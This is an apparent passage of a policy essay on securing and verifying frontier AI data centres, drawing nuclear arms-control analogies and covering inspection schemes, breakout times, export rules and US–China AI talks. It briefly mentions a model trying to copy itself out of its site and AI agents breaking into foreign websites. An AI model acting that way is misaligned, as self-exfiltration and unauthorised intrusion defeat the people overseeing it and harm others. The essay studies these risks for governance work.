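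Agreed rules still help an honest state in this example. If burial remained rare and alarming, a state that buried its site and then passed inspection would face a suspicion of about 22%, more than double the starting figure. Once the rules make burial normal, suspicion of the same state falls to 2.4%, because burial is no longer misleading evidence against it and the inspection can then distinguish honest states from dishonest ones.

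These percentages also depend on what states expect others to conclude from burial. If every government treats burial as a sign of a breakout, a state planning one may stay above ground to avoid attention, which leaves its project open to attack. Making burial normal would remove this deterrent to burial as well as the evidence of a possible breakout.

The result depends most on the share of breakout states that would pass inspection, here 20%. If better deception raised that share to 60%, passing would lower suspicion only to about 7%. At 90%, suspicion would stay at about 10%, the same as before the observer had any evidence. The calculation also assumes that burial doesn't make cheating easier, but a tunnel with rooms that inspectors don't know about would. A security measure can therefore reveal nothing by itself and still make the inspection meant to reveal a breakout unreliable.

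### A regime in six parts

An AI regime built on this reasoning would need some rules that keep ordinary security measures from looking hostile, and others that a state preparing a breakout would find hard to satisfy. Such a regime is hypothetical, but there are precedents for its parts in nuclear practice.

| Part of the regime | Nuclear model | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Each state outlines the attackers that its sites must defeat | The published outline of the American design basis threat | Name a foreign army, so that any fortification seems justified |
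| A list of measures that nobody questions | INFCIRC/225 | Use permitted secrecy to cover forbidden work |
| A list of measures to notify and explain before construction | The modified Code 3.1, on early design information | Give a true but incomplete reason, such as fear of attack |
| Declarations of sites and chips | Safeguards declarations and material accounting | Leave out a site, or smuggle chips into one |
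| Inspection of how the state uses the chips | Safeguards inspections | Disguise the work, or expel the inspectors |
| A pledge not to attack declared sites | The India–Pakistan agreement | Sabotage a site anonymously, or deny that it qualifies |

Other governments could compare the threat a state declares with the building it protects. If the state says it is guarding against criminals and spies, that would explain vetted staff and shielded rooms but not 80 metres of rock overhead. The state could justify the rock by naming foreign air forces as a threat, but it would have to do so openly, and its rivals could then ask why it expects an attack.

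A measure should go on the unquestioned list only if it is about as useful to honest states as to states preparing a breakout, and if it doesn't obstruct inspectors. Guards, vetting, access controls, encrypted weights and rules requiring two people for sensitive work would probably qualify. So would most of the room construction in the SL5 draft, if inspectors can enter the rooms.

The list of measures that states must notify and explain should include burying facilities, installing air defences and dispersing chips among many sites. It might also include building private power stations, because a site that draws nothing from the public grid is harder to monitor from outside. A state would give notice when it decided to build, as the nuclear rule that Iran disputed over Fordow requires. Honest states also want shelter, so an announced tunnel would be only weak evidence of a breakout. If satellites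 found a tunnel before the state announced it, that would be much stronger evidence, because an honest state would have had little reason to hide it.

Inspectors would do better to count chips than buildings. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to monitor AI rules and a separate agreement to control advanced chips. He notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips that governments failed to register before the agreement would be harder to find.

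The pledge not to attack is the hardest part to design. The India–Pakistan agreement applies regardless of an installation's purpose. An equally unconditional pledge for AI would protect even a state that had just expelled its inspectors. As a compromise, the pledge could lapse only after an event that everyone can observe, such as inspectors losing access for a fixed number of days, and not because of one government's accusation.

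*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a violator, and could then disrupt the violator's project by other means. This would preserve the threat of disruption that MAIM depends on, but a state that feared disruption would have more reason to fortify its sites.

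### What published verification proposals offer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates of what inspectors could do. In its scenario, the United States and China check each other's compliance, and a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on deception. The table shows some of the paper's ratings.

| Measure | What it involves | Feasibility | Time needed |
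|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners report every AI chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip counts | Inspectors visit to identify and count the chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitored entrances | Both sides watch what goes in and out | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on network links | Small groups of chips can exchange little data with other groups | High | 1–2 years |
| Activity signatures | Inspectors record power use and network traffic during approved work, then watch for changes | High | Under 2 years |
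| Partial re-running | A trusted facility repeats parts of a declared training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | A site where neither side can steal or fake the data | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Tamper-proof device beside each chip | A secure processor reports on or restricts the chip's work | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means a measure needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times cover design and implementation, and assume worldwide political commitment like America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

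Two of Scher and Thiergart's proposals combine protection with verification. Operators and governments would work together to improve data-centre security, mainly so that nobody could remove declared chips and use them elsewhere. Existing security may already be good enough for that if countries cooperate. Ideally the same work would also keep model weights from leaking, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be much harder to achieve and harder for an auditor to confirm.

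Monitored entrances would let both sides watch chips and other equipment pass through a site's gates. Ordinary fences and cameras are probably enough if both sides can monitor them. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons are a precedent for continuous monitoring. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside the building.

These measures show that the chips are still in the building, but inspectors need other methods to find out what the chips are doing. One method is partial re-running, in which the operator keeps a detailed record of a training run, including the training data and copies of the unfinished model. A trusted facility repeats a few short segments and checks that it gets the same results. The inspectors then add up the verified work and compare it with the total work the chips could have done. The site passes if the unexplained computing time is too short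 for a forbidden run.

A state could cheat this accounting by presenting one large training run as many small ones, so inspectors may need proof that each run began from random numbers and not from an earlier run's results. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which can raise a run's computing from, say, 10 units to 15. A state could also claim the higher figure for a run that used only 10 and hide other work in the difference. Power readings alone are weak evidence, because a state could slow its training by 20% to make its power use look like that of running models for customers.

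Limits on the speed of network links between groups of chips can physically slow a large training run. In such a run, the groups work on different data and repeatedly share corrections to the model's weights. Answering customers' questions requires much less traffic between groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that each exchange carries 2 terabytes and the run needs 100,000 exchanges. On a link of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, and all of them would take about 50 years.

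Better methods could weaken the limit quickly. If developers made one five-hundredth as many exchanges and compressed each to a quarter of its size, the total would fall to about nine days. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training, which spreads a run across loosely connected chips, may defeat this approach. They also focus on large training runs, but other work could be dangerous too. A project in which AI systems improved their successors through thousands of small experiments might pass an inspection designed to catch one large run.

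Hardware built into AI chips could eventually supply more direct evidence. Some AI chips have a protected area that can prove which program ran without revealing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technique still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, separates two tasks that a single inspection can't cover. Inspectors must check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state has no undeclared computing elsewhere. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence: features inside chips, devices that tap network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

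Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation, though their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Combining several layers could still help. If two checks each missed 45% of breakouts and failed independently, together they would miss about 20%, the figure in the invented example, but the second check would add nothing if the same hidden site defeated both.

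Inspecting declared sites does not help detect work done elsewhere. Suppose half of all breakout states would use a hidden site and would pass inspection at their declared one as often as honest states do. The share of breakout states that pass would rise from 20% to about 58%, and the estimated probability that a state that passes is preparing a breakout would be about 6.6% instead of 2.4%. Inspections therefore need to be combined with a reliable count of chips.

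### How much warning inspectors could give

A check that reveals a breakout is useful only if other governments still have time to act. Analysts calculate breakout times for centrifuges, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes it possible to estimate a similar time for AI.

The draft would forbid new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The table assumes that a state uses half of each H100's capacity of 989 trillion operations a second. It includes 10²⁶ operations because Belfield describes that as the emerging threshold for extra regulation in 2024.

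| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 4 years | About 400 years |
| 1,000 | About 23 days | About 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | Under 6 hours | About 23 days |

The limit of 16 chips works well against a small secret project. At a large declared site, a state could pass the lower threshold on the same day it expelled its inspectors. Even weekly visits would be useless there, so the draft provides for continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues keep existing chips in place so that people can go on using current AI, but they acknowledge the concern that this makes breakout too quick. If states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

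A state could cross a threshold without gaining a decisive lead, however. Several existing models took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and nobody knows how many a superintelligence would need. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that fully automated research would take months or years to produce one, the expulsion of inspectors could still give enough warning. Limits that take physical work to remove would add time. For example, a state might need weeks to replace its restricted network links, while it can ignore a written limit at once.

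The estimates will also go out of date faster than the nuclear ones. The draft cites a trend in which the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, 16 chips would do the work of 432 today, and keeping the same level of control would require a monitoring threshold below one chip. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips. Those restrictions would involve inspectors interviewing scientists and would go far beyond any rule for guarding nuclear plants.

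### Security that blinds monitors

Strong protection removes many of the clues that foreign governments now rely on. The shielding, isolated networks and vetting that stop a thief from taking a model's weights also stop an intelligence service from learning that training has begun. This is a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

A regime would have to replace stolen information with information that the host agrees to provide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to do this without weakening the site's security. A device on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world would turn the passing data into short fingerprints, called hashes. The foreign verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data.

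Later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute different data, because its hashes would not match. If a fraction f of the records were false, a random sample of n would include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With one false record in every 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one about 96% of the time.

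Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Passive splitters in the optical cable would send copies of the light to both parties, so the operator could confirm that only hashes left the site. The device would also alter message timing and the unused parts of message labels, where a cheat might hide information.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design requires physical monitoring of the building, so that nobody adds an unwatched cable, and it does not cover undeclared sites. It makes the results of secret work hard to take out of the building but does not directly prevent the work. A state might therefore train a dangerous model inside, keep it there, and expel the monitors when it was ready to use the model.

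Security can make monitoring easier at a site that admits inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing a model's weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. If the weights can leave, inspectors have to worry about copies running anywhere in the world.

### Inspectors as spies

A state that lets inspectors in has to worry about what they will learn beyond whether it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that the state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage, and for some weapons no level of access meets both conditions.

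One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Other governments were never reassured, which contributed to the war of 2003. In the terms of the earlier example, Iraq was an honest state that failed the inspection. If fear of spying made 40% of honest states refuse, and 80% of breakout states still failed or refused, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that a state was preparing a breakout from 10.5% to only about 19%.

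AI sites look like a difficult case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares them with missile silos, which outsiders can recognise and count, and with biotechnology plants, where the same tank may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is visible like a silo, but it may mix commercial, scientific and military work like a biotechnology plant. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how a laboratory organises its research and how quickly the state could mobilise its computers for war.

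Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) judges a new monitoring technology partly by whether states can show that they control the information it collects. It also considers how the technology affects states' ability to hide activities and to observe others without permission. Daley adds that AI analysis could extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a state handed them over. States would then share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

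His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer to an agreed question from everything else and lets the host check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The hashing device is meant to do this for network traffic. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies more on procedure. Inspectors could examine code and data on site but could not take away data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues admit that verification still risks leaking sensitive information.

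Daley calls it conjecture whether filterability can work against a determined state. That seems right, and it is a reason for inspectors to ask narrow questions. A monitor can count chips without learning how a model works. Whether a research programme is close to automating itself is a much broader question, and inspectors could hardly answer it without seeing the secrets the site is meant to protect.

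### Declarations as target lists

Inspectors can also collect information for an air strike. Coe and Vaynman list this among the risks of arms control, and Iran complained of it after its declared plants were bombed.

A large data centre is hard to hide, so disclosing its coordinates may tell a major power little that it doesn't already know. Declaring its chips reveals more. Scher and Thiergart note that AI data centres are hard to tell from other ones by satellite, and cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A list showing which of these held the best chips would save an attacker a lot of work.

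A regime could limit the damage by giving the public only totals and keeping detailed plans with a small inspectorate. Several servers could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer their signals. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible within two to four years. It would show that a chip was in the right region without identifying the room. But current chips may not be secure enough to prevent a state from faking the answer, and inspectors searching for hidden computers would still need floor plans.

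The conflict over the number of sites is harder to resolve. Scher and Thiergart want states to gather their AI chips in fewer places, because inspectors could then monitor them more easily. Mazarr wants facilities dispersed so that no attack can destroy them all. A state that followed Scher and Thiergart's advice would have fewer sites to declare, but it would lose more if any one of them were attacked. It would need a credible promise that nobody would attack them, or much stronger physical defences.

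### Lawful cover for a breakout

The regime could also help a state that is willing to wait before cheating. Such a state might accept every rule, bury its data centre with everyone's approval and pass inspections for years. It could then expel the inspectors and begin a breakout. The expulsion would be strong evidence of its intentions, but by then no rival could destroy the data centre.

Adding protections in stages could reduce this risk. Other governments could accept guards and secure rooms immediately, but accept deep burial only after continuous monitoring and physical limits on the chips were working. They could also agree on a level of hardening that would stop drones but not a major power's heaviest weapons. MAIM's supporters would probably like that limit, but Mazarr would object that it leaves every site open to the kind of attack that could start a war.

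Even perfect detection might not be enough if the prize is sufficiently large. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when one state relies on its own intelligence to watch another, a deal can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the total value that the deal saves for both sides, and G is the cheater's gain from success compared with having no deal. The cost of trying is k, and δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most that the other state can threaten to take away, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

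If detection is certain, τ equals 1 and the condition becomes δS ≥ δλG − k. Even then, it fails when λG exceeds S + k/δ, because a state may succeed before its rival can respond. G could be that large if superintelligence gives its owner lasting dominance. Mazarr expects progress to come in small steps that rivals can match. If so, G is smaller and even imperfect monitoring may be enough.

Daley reaches a similar conclusion about which states would join. States that doubt a short lead would last have reason to warn each other, because surprise would harm both sides. A leading state that expected its advantage to become permanent would have little reason to admit monitors, while the states behind it would be eager to have them.

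## How such obligations could come into force for AI

Governments have not agreed on how to guard a frontier AI site. But parts of an agreement are starting to appear in national laws, export conditions, technical guidance and talks between states, which is also where the nuclear rules took shape.

### Security duties in national law

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the existing laws. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The label applies by default to any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine violators a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed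 it, while Meta refused.

A company that signs the code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. A draft from March 2025 made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final text dropped that requirement. The code's objectives include keeping a register of every stored copy of unreleased weights, encrypting the weights, limiting who can enter the rooms that hold them, and searching those rooms for intruders and hidden devices. They also include guarding against a model that tries to copy itself out. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since securing it would achieve little.

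California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 contained the phrase "sophisticated actors", but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

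None of these laws expressly requires a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service. They also let the company decide most of what it must defend against, whereas the government gives a nuclear operator its design basis threat. SB 53 is also weak on reporting, because a developer must report unauthorised access to its weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If spies quietly copied a model, its developer might have nothing to report.

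*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines what made security rules work in seven American regimes, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a regime needs an authority with enough staff and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. If any of these is weak, fewer companies comply and gaps in security become more common.

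American nuclear plants have a specialised regulator, a design basis threat, inspections with mock attacks, and licences that an operator can lose. Under SB 53, each company writes its own requirements, the law provides for no inspections of data centres, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. Halting a training run to investigate an alarm could easily cost a company more than the fine.

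Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches for AI, which they rate as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a government regulator enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Approval as a condition of federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
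| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the regulatory approach is expected to defend against attacks by states. Government testers would try to break into a company's systems, inspectors would visit, and the regulator could suspend operations. This approach would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department, while the contracting approach could start with changes to purchasing rules. The law could also lapse, as the American programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists did in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

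National laws have some effect on rivals. For example, a Chinese company that offers a large enough model in Europe comes under the AI Act. But the Act exempts military and national-security uses, much as the nuclear Convention excludes military material, and it mainly applies to models that companies put on the market. A model built for a breakout would probably fall outside the Act for both reasons.

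China can also require its companies to protect their model weights without another government's consent. Its cybersecurity law sets stricter rules for operators of critical information infrastructure, and its national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 that lists theft of model parameters among the risks. Many states found the nuclear treaty's protection duty easier to accept because they already had domestic rules for protecting nuclear material.

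### Security as a condition of supply

Nuclear exporters made physical protection a condition of sale, and the United States came close to doing the same with AI chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also controlled exports of some model weights. Data centres abroad could get easier access to chips by becoming "validated end users". Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that baseline security obligations for these users were to take effect on 15 January 2026. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that the safeguards for weights included keeping them on separate servers from other companies' data.

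The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the removal also ended the programme for validated data centres.

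The department's export-control bureau says the new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is instead meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

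This unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at half capacity, they would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, but a customer might try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites.

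Sellers now have to learn a lot about a data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a red flag. The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes. The records could later help inspectors find out who was using which chips, but they are meant to stop restricted customers from getting computing power rather than to protect model weights from theft. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that the old framework took account of the security requirements a recipient had agreed to, while the new one targets remote access.

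Individual deals can still include security terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. The department called these requirements rigorous but did not list them in its announcement.

Such terms matter most where American regulators have no jurisdiction. Shah and Feldman point out that over 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies. A Chinese company's servers may stand inches from an American developer's, and a technician with regular access could plant a device or swap a part. Shah and Feldman suggest standards for access, staff screening and hardware. There may be fewer American sites abroad to protect, however. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers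 few results* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country.

A seller's conditions work only on buyers who need its goods. In the 1970s, nuclear exporters therefore had influence over countries like the Philippines, but not over the Soviet Union, which could build its own reactors. China's dependence on foreign AI chips is somewhere in between. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese buyers would have to show they had adequate security procedures and could not use the chips for military purposes.

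By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" as China developed its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. Even so, a country trying to do without American chips is unlikely to accept intrusive conditions to buy second-tier ones.

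Belfield would turn these conditions into an international bargain. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulations. That could improve security in many countries that want data centres but can't make chips. The agreement would influence China only while Chinese chips remained clearly worse and the United States was willing to sell better ones. Trump has said he would accept not selling China any.

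### Guidance without a treaty

INFCIRC/225 shaped national laws before any treaty on nuclear security existed, and similar guidance for AI would need no ratification. It would become binding only when a regulator, customer or insurer required it. But both American and Chinese engineers would have to trust its author, so simply exporting the drafts from NIST and the SL5 Task Force would not work.

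The international network of government AI safety institutes has relevant expertise. Belfield wants it to grow into an international agency that would first run joint tests of models, then develop safeguards, and later try out inspections of data centres. When he wrote in 2024, its members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. The network has also focused on testing models, which requires different skills from guarding buildings.

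The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a more promising candidate. American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to it, and companies in both countries already hire auditors to certify them under ISO 27001, its information security standard. The same auditors could certify companies under a supplement on model weights. But ISO standards usually take years to write, and one acceptable to most companies would probably require only about SL3 security.

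Governments may also suspect that a rival has deliberately weakened shared guidance. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had put a hidden weakness into a method for generating random numbers that both NIST and ISO had adopted as a standard. NIST withdrew it the following year. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have reason to be wary of American advice on encryption, and an American laboratory would be just as wary of Chinese advice. Shared guidance could begin with rules about doors, staff and searches, which are easier to check for hidden weaknesses.

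Issuing such guidance through the United Nations would involve the most countries but might lose American support. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which would face the opposite problem.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

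In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

China's Commerce Ministry says the first AI dialogue took place that September, as part of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced two further steps. One was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the other was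 a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes these terms and says the next exchange was due by November.

The news site Arab48 points out that the fact sheet does not specify who will run the channel or which incidents should trigger its use. Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their meeting without a formal AI agreement.

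Over the following weeks, outside experts discussed what the channel would need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

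The channel is a little like the warning duties in Article 5 of the nuclear Convention. But if it relied on laws like SB 53 for information, the two governments might not learn of a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. A company might also withhold a report if it thought the report would end up in Beijing. Triolo says that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

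The talks broadened in November but did not become much more precise. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later his government released the chip rule, which Treasury had helped to write.

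Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details.

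The published accounts of these meetings don't list the security of data centres or model weights as a subject. The protocol that Bessent described in May comes closest, because a criminal group could exploit a powerful model by stealing it. Chinese officials have spoken of AI safety in general terms and been much more specific about chips. The scholar He Weiwen told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Washington must take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new rule. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If American negotiators raised site security now, their Chinese counterparts could easily mistake it for another form of export control.

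Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between America and China allow. China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to share what it knows.

### Slow treaties and private owners

The nuclear process took 44 years, from the first meeting of experts in 1972 to a binding duty to protect domestic material in 2016. Belfield expects the AI institutions he proposes to take years or decades, though he thinks governments can build them in small steps. Companies could train many generations of models in that time.

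National rules can take effect much faster than a treaty, but governments can also drop them quickly. California passed SB 53 and brought it into force within about a year. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration stopped enforcing it, well before the security obligations for data centres were due to begin. A company deciding whether to build a shielded data centre, which takes years, can't plan around rules that change this often. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but its technical requirements might be out of date by the time it took effect.

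Negotiators could put the basic duty in a treaty and the technical requirements in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a partial precedent, since its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification. An AI treaty with a similar arrangement could let members update its thresholds as models improve. The EU code's exemption for models weaker than freely available ones adjusts without a vote, because the cutoff rises whenever someone releases a better freely available model.

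Because a treaty binds only governments, the United States would also have to pass laws or use contracts to bind the private companies that own AI sites. The need for legislation was one reason the United States took seven years to ratify the nuclear Amendment after the Senate approved it. Many American reactors are privately owned too, but their operators have always needed a federal licence, and until 1964 the government owned the nuclear fuel. AI companies have already built sites without a comparable licence.

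Companies can also argue that strict rules would help foreign competitors. Mitch and colleagues take this concern seriously and warn that heavy requirements could shut out small firms. Trump shares the companies' dislike of regulation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Federal contracts and chip licences may therefore be the most practical ways to impose security duties while he is president, because he can use both without going to Congress.

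One advantage of private ownership is that companies can act before their governments agree. A developer in California and another in Hangzhou could adopt the same ISO standard next year. But it would be hard to convince each government that the other country's developer was complying. American officials already worry that China's intelligence laws can force a Chinese company to help the state, so they would put little trust in that company's certificate.

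### Starting with criminals and terrorists

A first agreement could cover only theft by groups that don't work for a state. Each government would make stealing model weights a crime, require roughly SL3 protection for models above an agreed capability level, and warn the other if somebody stole a dangerous model. Each government would keep control of its own inspections, as states do under the nuclear Convention.

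The Chinese and American governments have already endorsed the aim. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for joint work to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and the American account of the May talks describes much the same purpose. Neither state would have much strategic reason to refuse SL3 protection, either. It wouldn't keep out a leading intelligence service, so neither would lose much of its ability to spy on the other or sabotage its projects.

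However, the line between criminals and rivals is hard to draw. On 8 September 2026, American agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models, and that the Chinese government may have known, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If a ban on non-state theft covered this kind of copying, Washington could demand that Beijing prosecute some of China's most important AI companies. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by limiting the ban to the theft of model weights, but that would leave out one of the main American complaints.

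A deeper objection is that the agreement would not address what the two governments fear most. In the same article, Bessent says that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Knowing that a Chinese laboratory vets its night staff would not make an official who believes this feel safer. The agreement would not limit how deep China could bury a data centre, nor would it help Americans find out what the chips inside were doing. Chinese officials would have the same doubts about American sites.

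The objection is right about the rivalry, but it isn't a reason to reject the agreement, because keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists is worthwhile even if the United States and China compete as before. Officials who have handled a theft together would also know whom to call in a worse crisis. The agreement is unlikely to grow into something larger by itself. States took 26 years to agree to extend the nuclear Convention to domestic sites, and even then they left out inspections. Governments that want to see how a rival uses its chips would therefore need to start separate negotiations.
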